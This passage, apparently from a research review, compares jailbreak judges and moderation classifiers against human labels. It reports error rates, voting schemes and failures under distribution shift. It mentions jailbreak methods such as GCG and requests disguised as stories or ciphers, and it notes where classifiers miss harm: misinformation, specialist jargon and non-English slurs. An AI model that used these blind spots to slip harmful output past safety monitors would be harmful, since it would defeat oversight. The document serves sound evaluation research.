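| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
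| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.900 |
| StrongREJECT, instructed | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.846 |

On mean absolute error, OpenAI's endpoint seems to beat GPT-4 Judge and PAIR's judge, both of which are language models with grading instructions. It does so only because most of the responses were harmless. The endpoint gave responses that people scored 0 an average of 0.019, and its error on the rest was 0.761. If p is the share of responses that people scored above 0, then

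0.761p + 0.019(1 − p) = 0.197, so p ≈ 0.24

A judge that gave every response a score of 0 would be wrong by at most 1 on these 24% and exactly right on the other 76%, so its mean absolute error would be at most 0.24, lower than GPT-4 Judge's. The endpoint's error of 0.761 on harmful responses is a better guide to its value as a judge than its overall error. Its ranking of the jailbreak methods also had almost no relation to the human ranking.

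Souly and colleagues' own judges did best, but they had designed them to measure the same thing that the labellers were rating. The instructed version asks a language model whether the response is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. The last two are ratings from 1 to 5, again rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

The study first appeared in February 2024, before OpenAI replaced its classifier and added the "illicit" categories, so the endpoint might be expected to do better now. Wan and colleagues ran the default version in May 2026. They used GCG to attack two older Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with all 520 AdvBench requests, and one of the researchers labelled the 1,040 responses. Only 48 counted as successful attacks. Five of their eight judges made the following errors (precision and recall follow from the counts):

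| Judge | Harmful responses missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's endpoint | 35 | 45 | 22% | 27% | 0.21 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 82% | 56% | 0.65 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 60% | 85% | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 69% | 94% | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o with written criteria | 9 | 8 | 83% | 81% | 0.81 |

The upgraded endpoint was still a poor judge. Its accuracy was 92%, but a judge that never flagged anything would have scored 95%. Of its 35 misses, 23 were responses to requests for misinformation, which it has no category for. Most of the false alarms were refusals. Of the 34 Llama 3 responses that it flagged but the annotator did not count as successes, 32 contained a standard refusal phrase, mostly in answer to requests about bombs or other weapons. The endpoint received only the response, and it evidently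 classified refusals that mentioned a bomb as harmful.

Llama Guard 3 missed only three successful attacks, even though Wan and colleagues left the list of harm categories out of its prompt. The recall figures are rough because there were so few harmful responses. The 95% confidence interval is about 83% to 98% for Llama Guard 3 and 17% to 41% for OpenAI's endpoint, so the gap between those two is real. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o are too close to rank. None of these studies tested Llama Guard 4.

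### The HarmBench classifier in four tests

The HarmBench classifier isn't a moderation tool, but so many studies include it that it shows how much a judge's error rates depend on the sample. Samples from four studies gave these results:

| Sample | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 87% | 27% |
| SORRY-Bench | 49% | 3% |
| 596 responses in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) | 97% | 16% |
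| GCG attacks (Wan and colleagues) | 56% | 0.6% |

The false positive rate in the third row follows from the published precision (0.835), recall (0.974) and accuracy (0.901). These figures also imply that about 45% of the responses were harmful.

Chao and colleagues noticed that many of the false alarms on JailbreakBench came from the harmless XSTest examples. This is probably because the HarmBench classifier checks whether the response is a clear instance of the behaviour in the request, and a good answer to a harmless question meets that test. A benchmark that contains only harmful requests would never trigger this error. Llama 3 70B had an advantage on a third of the sample because its prompt included a rule for harmless requests.

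The misses in the test by Wan and colleagues had a different cause. The classifier overlooked 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews. The same classifier would score much worse on a benchmark with many such requests than on one about malware.

The judge that Chao and colleagues chose for JailbreakBench has also had mixed results. It clearly outperformed the HarmBench classifier in 2024. But when *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared several published judges with human labels on the JailbreakQR dataset, the JailbreakBench judge had the lowest F1 score, 81.2%, while the HarmBench classifier scored 88.5%.

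A general language model with a prompt is not a safe substitute for a classifier. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, three small open models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. One of them, Qwen2.5 7B, had a precision of 94% but a recall of only 17%, so anyone who checked only the responses it flagged would have thought it was very accurate.

### What the human labels measure

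All these figures treat the human labels as correct, but people disagree about some responses. The six SORRY-Bench annotators all labelled the same sample of 100 responses, and the average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.91. The best judges in that study had kappas of about 0.8, which is not far below human agreement. Toxicity is harder to agree on, and the annotators in the study by Welbl and colleagues reached only 0.48 on a similar scale.

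Mistakes in the labels matter most when harmful responses are rare. Suppose 48 of 1,040 responses are truly harmful, and an annotator finds all of them but also mislabels 1% of the safe ones (10 responses) as harmful. A perfect judge would then appear to miss 10 of 58 harmful responses, a recall of 83%. A vote among several people removes some of these mistakes, which is a reason to trust the JailbreakBench labels more than a single annotator's.

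Annotators also can't reliably label outputs they can't check. Wan and colleagues found that someone with programming experience could tell whether code would work but might find an invented claim about an unfamiliar country plausible. Souly and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing requests that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less.

A larger difficulty is that the label depends on the instructions. The studies asked their annotators different questions:

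- SORRY-Bench's annotators decided whether the response complied with the request.
- StrongREJECT's labellers rated how far the model had been jailbroken, on a scale meant to capture how useful the response would be to an attacker.
- Wan and colleagues varied the rule with the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, steps towards the goal were enough even if they wouldn't work. For fake news or insults, the text had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes didn't count.

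Whether a classifier's verdict is an error depends on the rule used to label the output. If a model answers a request for bomb-making instructions with detailed steps that would never produce a bomb, Wan and colleagues would count the answer as a success, but a labeller who spotted the mistake and cared about usefulness would give it a low score. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. They would count this as a failure, but a SORRY-Bench annotator could reasonably call it compliance. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's endpoint both flagged the story for violence, which is an error under the first rule but may not be under the second.

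Evaluators also have to choose which version of a request annotators and judges see, because a jailbreak often disguises the original, for example as a story or a cipher. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), defines success as fulfilling the malicious intent of the original request. It leaves the disguised version out of the judge's input because the wording may hide that intent. SORRY-Bench's annotators likewise compared each response with the plain request. A guard model that receives the disguised version is judging the response against a different request from the one used by the people whose labels it is supposed to match.

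A jailbreak can also make a model more likely to answer but make its answers less useful. An earlier paper claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the responses were generally vague or incoherent. They suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable, and tested the idea with 37 methods. To rule out refusals as an explanation, they used Dolphin, a model that answers forbidden requests without a jailbreak. The methods that best overcame refusals in ordinary models tended to lower both the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's score on 171 harmless exam questions.

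A judge validated against human labels of compliance may therefore overstate the danger of these attacks, even if it matches those labels closely. Compliance is still the right target for a benchmark that tests whether models follow their rules, because a model that tries to help someone build a bomb has broken the rules even if it fails.

### The studies side by side

The table lists the tests in which people labelled responses to harmful requests. Figures are kappas unless noted otherwise. The figures for Chao and colleagues, Ran and colleagues and *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* are calculated from the published counts or rates.

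| Study | Responses | Share harmful or compliant | Human labels | Moderation tools | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran and colleagues | 50 | 62% | Human labels of attack success | Perspective 0.02; OpenAI (old) 0.24; Llama Guard 0.79 | Not given here |
| Chao and colleagues | 300 | 37% | Majority of three experts | Llama Guard 0.33; Llama Guard 2 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Xie and colleagues | 4,400 | About 30% | One of six researchers | Perspective 0.01; Llama Guard 2 0.41; WildGuard 0.61 | 0.53 |
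| Souly and colleagues | 1,361 | About 24% scored above 0 | Median of five labellers | OpenAI (old), error 0.197 | Error 0.090 |
| *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* | 596 | About 45% | Majority vote | None | 0.80 |
| *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* | JailbreakQR | Not given here | Human labels of attack success | None | Accuracy 88.3% |
| Wan and colleagues | 1,040 | 5% | One researcher | OpenAI (2026) 0.21; Llama Guard 3 0.79 | 0.65 |

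Figures are directly comparable only within a row, where the judges scored the same responses against the same labels. Even kappas can't be compared directly across rows, because kappa depends on how common harmful responses are. A judge with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have a kappa of 0.85 if 37% of the responses were harmful, as in JailbreakBench, but only 0.59 if 4.6% were, as in the sample from Wan and colleagues. Llama Guard 3's 0.79 is therefore a stronger result than a direct comparison with Llama Guard 2's 0.74 suggests, although many of the responses it judged were plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

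The ranking of two judges can also change between rows. Llama Guard 2 beat the HarmBench classifier on JailbreakBench but lost to it on SORRY-Bench. The results for Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint are more consistent. Perspective was close to chance in both of its tests. OpenAI's endpoint missed most of the harmful content in all three of its tests, which used different samples and covered both generations of its classifier.

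## How often the classifiers disagree with one another

Tests against human labels also show roughly how often two tools agree. In Wan and colleagues' test, OpenAI's endpoint flagged 58 of the 1,040 responses and Llama Guard 3 flagged 65. The published counts don't include the number of responses both tools flagged, but they limit what it could be. The endpoint caught 13 of the 48 successful attacks and Llama Guard 3 caught 45, so they had between 10 and 13 correct flags in common. They had between 0 and 20 false alarms in common, since Llama Guard 3 raised only 20. The two tools therefore disagreed about between 57 and 103 responses, and their kappa with each other was between 0.11 and 0.51. Their raw agreement was 90 to 95%, but only because both left most responses unflagged.

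The same calculation for the 50 jailbreak attempts that Ran and colleagues examined gives a kappa of 0.08 to 0.22 between OpenAI's older classifier and the first Llama Guard. Even two versions of the same tool can disagree often. On JailbreakBench, Llama Guard flagged about 60 of the 300 responses and Llama Guard 2 flagged about 123, so they disagreed on at least about 63.

### Seven systems on constructed hate speech

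The largest direct comparison covers only hate speech. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave the same sentences to seven systems: Perspective, the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral (a French AI company), and four general language models. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups, and added one of about 55 hateful phrases, such as "are a plague on society". Most then ended with one of 70 phrases that incited hostility or violence. This template produced 958,500 hateful sentences. They also built about 380,000 positive or neutral sentences, such as "All [group] are great people".

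These sentences are short, in English, and not chatbot responses to requests, so we can't use the results to estimate how often the tools would disagree on a jailbreak benchmark. But because the sentences differ only in known ways, we can use them to see what each tool reacts to.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint. The gaps were larger for some groups than for others. Six of the systems gave these average scores to hateful sentences about "woke people" and about Christians:

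| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 |

For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the seven systems' average scores was above 0.2. The systems agreed most closely on sentences containing the most severe slurs.

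These gaps partly reflect different scales. The language models rated how hateful each sentence was from 1 to 10, while the endpoints reported their confidence that it was hateful. A score near 0.5 from GPT-4o therefore means the sentence is moderately hateful, while the same score from Mistral's endpoint means uncertainty about whether it is hateful. Despite the gaps, all six systems in the table scored the sentences about Christians higher than those about "woke people".

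In other cases, the classifiers rank the same sentences in a different order. Mistral's endpoint gave positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan scores above 0.99, higher than its average for hateful sentences about "woke people". OpenAI's endpoint averaged 0.03 for the positive Klan sentences and 0.417 for the hateful "woke people" sentences, so no choice of thresholds could make the two endpoints agree. Fasching and Lelkes conclude that Mistral's endpoint relies heavily on which group a sentence mentions, while OpenAI's relies more on what the sentence says about the group. A policy against praising hate groups could justify Mistral's scores for the Klan, but the endpoint also averaged above 0.1 for positive sentences about blind people and white-collar workers.

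The classifiers also disagreed widely on sentences that combined praise with a slur. For racial slurs, especially anti-Black ones, Claude gave scores of 0.855 to 0.998 and OpenAI's endpoint gave 0.018 to 0.142. Whether "All [slur] are great people" is hate speech depends on whether the policy bans the slur itself or hateful sentiment.

Fasching and Lelkes checked whether the wording of their instructions could explain the differences between the language models. They tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, running each combination ten times. Each model gave nearly the same answers across prompts, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9, but the models disagreed substantially with one another. This suggests that prompt wording matters less than Ran and colleagues warned, although judging whether a jailbreak succeeded leaves more room for interpretation than rating a one-line insult.

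The study can't show which system was right, because nobody labelled the sentences individually. According to the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication, the two researchers went on to compare the systems' results with human perceptions of hate speech.

### Five commercial services on labelled text

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint, and services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft on four human-labeled datasets of hateful and harmless text. The tests ran between March and July 2024, before OpenAI replaced its classifier. Again, none of the text came from a chatbot answering a user.

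Their results help separate poor ranking from a badly placed threshold. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the chance that a tool scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The two error rates do, and the researchers appear to have used 0.5 throughout. On 50,000 reader comments from Civil Comments, the services did as follows:

| Service | AUC | False positive rate | False negative rate |
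|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 97.4% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Perspective | 97.2% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| OpenAI | 86.9% | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Microsoft | 81.7% | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Google | 67.4% | 58.4% | 1.8% |

Amazon's service and Perspective ranked the comments about equally well, but Perspective missed more than twice as many hateful ones and raised fewer than half as many false alarms. A lower threshold for Perspective would probably remove much of this difference. Google's service, by contrast, could not match Amazon's two error rates at any threshold unless its AUC were at least 85%.

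Perspective's threshold worked less well on ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written statements in which the hateful ones express prejudice without slurs. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Amazon's service missed only 51.9% of the hateful statements, even though its AUC was lower (79.2%, compared with 82.9% for Perspective). If the scores of hateful and harmless statements followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 82.9% would allow an accuracy of about 75% at the best threshold, but Perspective's actual accuracy was 61.6%.

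All the services tended to miss hate that was only implied. They also tended to flag harmless text that named a minority group, argued against hate speech or used a reclaimed slur. The extent of these errors varied greatly. Of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385.

### Disagreement among other kinds of judge

Jailbreak judges that aren't moderation classifiers also disagree. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built *PandaGuard*, a framework for testing jailbreaks, and used it to attack 49 models with 19 methods. They judged the responses with a search for refusal phrases and with three language models (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B). The phrase search agreed little with the language models (kappa of 0.071 to 0.126) and counted far more attacks as successful.

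Kappa can be this low even when the judges agree about which responses are worst. Suppose the phrase search counts 40% of attempts as successes and a language model counts 5%, all of which the phrase search also counts. Their kappa is only 0.15.

The three language models received the same instructions and agreed moderately with one another. Shen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave the response the maximum score of 10, so if one judge rated a response 9 and another rated it 10, they would count as disagreeing.

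The judges agreed more on sexual content and harassment than on malware and economic harm. Shen and colleagues suggest that safety guidelines may be clearer for some harms, and that judges draw the line between educational and harmful content in different places. For example, an explanation of how a computer virus spreads might be classified as educational by one judge and as harmful instructions by another, depending on how much detail each allows. The choice of judge is therefore likely to affect results more on a benchmark with many requests about hacking or fraud than on one about harassment.

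### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Two classifiers can disagree because they have different policies, thresholds or training data, or because the response is a borderline case that people would also disagree about. The remedies differ, so a researcher needs to know which of these caused the disagreement.

The simplest check is to compare the order in which the tools rank the responses before comparing their flags. Suppose three tools score five responses:

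| Response | Tool 1 | Tool 2 | Tool 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At a threshold of 0.5, tool 1 flags A, B and C, while tool 2 flags only A. Both rank the responses in the same order, so lowering tool 2's threshold to 0.3 makes them agree completely. Tool 3 flags B and D. It scores D highest, so no threshold would make it agree with tool 1.

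Spearman's rank correlation expresses this as one number. If d is the difference between a response's positions in the two rankings and n is the number of responses,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

This gives 1 for tools 1 and 2, and 1 − 6 × 14/120 = 0.3 for tools 1 and 3. On a real benchmark, the researcher should first leave out plain refusals, because most tools rank them near the bottom, which can make the rankings look more alike than they are for the remaining responses. Tools that return only a flag can't be compared this way.

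If the rankings differ, the next step is to sort the disagreements by harm category. Disagreements caused by a policy difference should cluster in categories that one tool lacks. The 23 misinformation responses that OpenAI's endpoint missed in Wan and colleagues' test form such a cluster. Llama Guard 3 missed only three attacks in total, so the two tools disagreed about at least 20 of those 23 responses. Changing the endpoint's threshold would be a poor fix because its score doesn't measure misinformation.

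With guard models, a researcher can also put the same policy in both prompts, so any remaining disagreement must come from something else, usually training. Chao and colleagues gave Llama Guard and Llama Guard 2 the same instructions on JailbreakBench, and the two still disagreed about at least a fifth of the responses. The models differ in both base model and training data, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It also doesn't rule out a difference in thresholds, because 0.5 could be a stricter cut-off for one model's scores than for the other's.

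To find out whether the remaining cases are ambiguous, several people can label them independently under the benchmark's policy. If they agree, at least one tool is wrong. If they disagree, a better classifier may not help, and the benchmark's designers may need to clarify their rule. Hartmann and colleagues did something similar when two of them read a sample of the services' apparent mistakes. They considered 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful after all, so some apparent errors are problems with the labels. They were unsure about another 11% and 13%, respectively.

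### Voting among classifiers

Researchers often respond to disagreement by taking a vote among the classifiers. Ran and colleagues' toolkit includes this option, and *RAG-Safety-Bench* used voting for its three guard models.

Voting works by cancelling errors that the judges make independently. If three judges each miss a share e of harmful responses, and a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, the majority misses

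3e² × (1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

The first term covers cases where exactly two judges miss the response, and the second covers cases where all three do. If e is 20%, the majority vote misses 10.4%.

A majority vote cannot correct errors that all the judges share. Suppose each of three judges misses 20% of harmful responses, but half of those misses are the same responses for all three, perhaps because none has a category for election misinformation. On the other 90% of harmful responses, each judge misses 11.1% independently, and the vote reduces this to 3.4%. The overall miss rate is 10% + 0.9 × 3.4% ≈ 13%. Adding more judges with the same gap could not bring it below 10%.

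Voting even makes matters worse when most of the judges are usually wrong. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements, Microsoft's service 63.9% and Amazon's 51.9%. If their errors were independent, different voting rules would give these results:

| Rule | Hateful statements missed | Harmless statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service alone | 52% | 7% |
| At least one of the three flags it | 25% | 23% |
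| At least two flag it | 70% | 1% |
| All three flag it | 96% | Less than 0.1% |

The majority vote would miss more hate than Amazon's service alone. The number of votes required works much like a threshold, so choosing a majority verdict for a benchmark also means choosing a balance between missed harm and false alarms.

Differences between the classifiers' policies can change that choice without anyone noticing. ShieldGemma's standard policies cover only four broad areas, so it will probably label a response safe if the harm falls outside them. A two-out-of-three rule then requires both of the other models to flag the response. If each catches 80% of such responses independently, the panel catches only 64%.

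In *HeteroGuard*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a panel of different models judges better than several copies of one model. They put 5,000 prompts, some harmless and some harmful, to five chat models. Their judges were six small general language models from different families, with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They formed every possible panel of three, 20 in all, and took a majority vote in each. For comparison, they also used three copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and Llama Guard 3 on its own. The table gives precision and then recall, in per cent, with the median across the 20 mixed panels:

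| Model that wrote the responses | Mixed panels | Three copies of Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B | 52.5 / 43.6 | 43.6 / 49.6 | 29.5 / 31.6 |
| GLM-4 32B | 28.7 / 41.4 | 23.6 / 51.4 | 15.3 / 26.7 |
| Phi-4 | 8.6 / 21.6 | 8.9 / 30.6 | 3.5 / 23.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 23.1 / 49.5 | 32.8 / 37.9 | 30.6 / 36.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.0 / 68.2 | 34.0 / 36.6 | 57.6 / 13.2 |

The mixed panels had better precision but worse recall than the three copies on the two GLM models, and the reverse on the two Qwen models. Their median F1 was higher than Llama Guard 3's on four of the five models, but higher than the three copies' on only two. Diversity therefore didn't reliably improve the verdicts. The choice of panel also mattered, with precision on GLM-4 32B ranging from 22.6% to 46.5% across the middle half of the 20 panels.

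The comparison is weak evidence against Llama Guard 3 in particular. Chen and colleagues treated the labels of a much larger language model, Qwen3 235B, as correct, and did not use labels from people. Qwen3 235B answered the same short question as the panels, "Is the answer harmful?", while Llama Guard 3 applied its own policy. Chen and colleagues had another language model check 100 of the labels, and it agreed with 99. This shows that two large models read the question similarly, but not that people would read it the same way.

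One example shows how a mixed panel can help. Phi-4 wrote a story in which a girl humiliates a sexist boy, and the reference model labelled it harmful. Three copies of Llama 3.1 all labelled it safe, but in a panel of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4, Qwen and Gemma outvoted Llama to label it harmful. Copies of one model share its systematic errors, so a vote among them can correct only errors caused by randomness in their answers.

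The number of votes can also be more useful than the majority verdict. Suppose 5% of responses are harmful, and each of three independent judges flags 70% of the harmful responses and 10% of the safe ones. The chance that a response is harmful then depends on the votes as follows:

| Judges that flag it | Chance that it is harmful |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 3 | 95% |

Chen and colleagues found the same rising pattern, with the most important jump between one vote and two. They recommend using such panels to pick responses for closer review, not to certify the rest as safe. For a benchmark, this could mean sending every response with one or two votes to human annotators. But the table's extreme values depend on the judges being independent. Judges with similar training can all make the same mistake, so the annotators should also check a sample of the unanimous verdicts.

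## Accuracy on text unlike the training data

Judges can make the same mistakes when their training data all lacked the same kind of text. A distribution shift is a difference between the text used to train or validate a classifier and the text it now scores. Benchmarks cause this shift when they cover a new subject or language, or test a chatbot that writes differently from those in the training data. Liu and colleagues found that classifiers' calibration varied with the chatbot whose outputs they scored, and their accuracy can too.

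### From one dataset to another

The early evidence compares classifiers on several developers' test data. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard, OpenAI's endpoint and Perspective on data from three sources in 2023. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*, added a test set that they had built at Nvidia. The AUPRC scores were as follows:

| Test set | Type of text | Llama Guard | OpenAI's endpoint | Perspective |
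|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard's | Requests | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Llama Guard's | Responses | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's | Requests | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | Requests | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |
| Aegis | Requests and conversations | 0.930 | 0.895 | 0.860 |

OpenAI's endpoint had an AUPRC of 0.856 on OpenAI's own data and 0.588 on ToxicChat. Perspective, which had no connection with either dataset, fell almost as far, from 0.787 to 0.532. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from ToxicChat being a harder test for classifiers in general, rather than from its text being unfamiliar to OpenAI's endpoint. ToxicChat uses a different definition of harm, and its text comes from real conversations with chatbots, where harmful messages are probably rarer, which lowers AUPRC.

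Comparing the tools on the same data gives a better idea of how much familiar text helps. Llama Guard beat OpenAI's endpoint by 0.181 on requests from its own test set, but lost by 0.009 on OpenAI's. On ToxicChat, which neither company built, it won by 0.038. Even that lead is uncertain, because Llama Guard scored 0.664 when Ghosh and colleagues reran it on ToxicChat with its normal policy instead of the dataset's. The choice of policy made as much difference as the choice of tool.

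Scores on the Aegis data are high partly because so much of it is harmful. Of its 1,199 test items, 639 are unsafe, 412 are safe and 148 are ambiguous. Random scoring would get an AUPRC of about 0.53 if the ambiguous items count as safe, or 0.66 if they count as unsafe. Llama Guard may also have had an advantage because its training data and the Aegis data both drew their opening messages from Anthropic's work on harmlessness.

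On the Aegis data, Perspective had an AUPRC of 0.860 but an F1 of only 0.24, and OpenAI's endpoint had an F1 of 0.34. If neither tool raised any false alarms, these F1 scores correspond to recalls of about 14% and 20%. Both tools ranked text by harmfulness much better than chance, but their thresholds were far too high for this data.

Further training helped mainly with this second problem. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard on their own data to make Aegis Guard Defensive, which treats ambiguous text as unsafe. AUPRC rose only from 0.930 to 0.941, but F1 rose from 0.62 to 0.85. A researcher with a few hundred labelled examples from a new dataset might get much of the F1 improvement just by choosing a new threshold.

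Most of these tests used requests, whereas a benchmark needs verdicts on responses. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, compared 16 classifiers on responses from several datasets, including their own set of text about finance, medicine and law. F1 scores for seven of the classifiers, in per cent, were:

| Classifier | BeaverTails | HarmBench | WildGuardMix | ExpGuard's specialist text |
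|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverDam | 89.9 | 58.4 | 63.4 | 70.3 |
| HarmBench classifier (Llama 2) | 72.0 | 84.3 | 45.7 | 64.5 |
| WildGuard | 84.1 | 86.3 | 75.8 | 77.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.0 | 84.5 | 70.5 | 84.2 |
| ExpGuard | 81.8 | 85.5 | 78.3 | 92.7 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 15.7 | 20.6 | 37.1 | 0.6 |
| Perspective | 19.3 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 0.6 |

BeaverDam, the moderation model that Ji and colleagues trained on BeaverTails, had the highest F1 of all 16 models on that dataset but trailed WildGuard by 28 points on HarmBench. The HarmBench classifier did well on HarmBench and badly on WildGuardMix. WildGuard's results varied much less. A classifier's score on its developers' dataset is therefore a poor predictor of its score on benchmarks built by others.

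### Specialist subjects

Technical vocabulary can hide harm from a classifier. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value that a lender or regulator assigns to an asset because of its risk. Choi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for ways to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations. The user wants help misleading people about risk, but the request contains no alarming words, and a classifier that doesn't know this meaning of "haircut" has little evidence that the request is harmful.

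To build their dataset, Choi and colleagues collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful requests around them. They also turned Wikipedia articles into harmless requests. They used Mistral 7B to write compliant responses and Gemma 3 27B to write refusals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max then labelled each text, and the team kept a text only if at least two models chose the same harm category. The test set has 2,275 items.

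Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint detected almost no harmful content. In medicine, both had an F1 of 2.0% on responses, the score a classifier would get by catching one harmful response in a hundred with no false alarms. In finance and law, both scored zero. The guard models' overall scores varied widely, from 84.2% for Llama Guard 3 to 46.5% for the original Llama Guard and 9.3% for ShieldGemma.

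ExpGuard, the guard model that Choi and colleagues trained on similar data, had an F1 of 92.7% on responses, compared with 77.4% for WildGuard. Little of this lead seems to come from training on specialist text. When Choi and colleagues retrained ExpGuard without any specialist examples, its F1 on requests fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, but its F1 on responses only fell to 92.0%. The lead may have more to do with familiar writing and labelling, since the same models wrote and labelled responses for both the training and test data.

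There is also reason for some caution about the labels. The people who checked the finance portion had banking experience and agreed closely with the three language models (kappa of 0.98 on responses), but they were members of the research team. No experts checked the medical or legal portions. The team also discarded the 4.8% of generated specialist texts whose category the language models could not agree on, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

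Llama Guard 3's F1 on ExpGuard's legal responses was 80.4%, compared with the 44.2% that Kang and colleagues found on legal text. Kang and colleagues paired each harmful text with a nearly identical harmless one, whereas many of ExpGuard's harmless responses are refusals, which are much easier to tell apart from harmful help. A classifier's score can depend as much on how hard the harmless examples are as on how unfamiliar the subject is.

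In *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) combined 13 earlier datasets into GuardEval, which covers hate speech, medical safety, jailbreaks and everyday social norms. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on it to make a guard model called GGuard, and tested it against others on about 6,000 further examples. On requests, GGuard had a macro F1 (the average of its F1 scores for safe and unsafe text) of 0.832, compared with 0.64 for the 2024 version of OpenAI's endpoint and 0.61 for Llama Guard 3. On responses, GGuard scored 0.794 and the other two scored below 0.60.

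GGuard had an advantage because its developers trained it on text from the same 13 sources and with the same labelling rules. The labels are also uneven. One response in GuardEval explains how to build a shotgun but is labelled as sexual content, and both GGuard and Llama Guard classified it as safe. A request for a detailed plan to reconstruct the Taj Mahal is labelled unsafe. For examples with conflicting labels, Machlovi and colleagues took a vote among the original label, OpenAI's endpoint and Llama Guard, so two of the classifiers they tested helped decide some of the correct answers. This should have raised those two classifiers' scores, but they still trailed GGuard by about 0.2. The result supports the claim that classifiers generally do worse on unfamiliar text and labels, but the exact size of the gap means little.

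### Languages and identity terms

Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. At a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7, a benchmark would count the insult in English and miss it in Hindi. The example dates from 2021, when Jigsaw launched its multilingual model, so the scores may have changed since. A single word is also weak evidence of Perspective's average accuracy in Hindi.

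Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence from 2025 that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A chatbot that is equally polite in every language could therefore score as more toxic in German than in English, and its developer might try to fix a problem that doesn't exist. Multilingual benchmarks that use Perspective can still compare two models in the same language if the errors affect both models alike, but comparing one model's toxicity across languages is much riskier.

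Inan and colleagues explicitly don't guarantee that Llama Guard performs adequately in other languages, since its training examples were all in English.

Some errors depend on who a text is about. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic just because they named an identity. Jigsaw published the finding and ran a public competition to reduce the problem. Hartmann and colleagues cite later evidence that Perspective disproportionately flags LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs, while missing some hatred against marginalised groups. The false alarms that Welbl and colleagues found after detoxification fit this pattern.

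Researchers outside Jigsaw can measure these differences but can't easily explain them. Perspective's errors on a dialect, for instance, could come from the texts in its training data, the instructions to annotators or the annotators' own beliefs. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw did not document enough about its annotators for others to tell these causes apart.

### Changes of style

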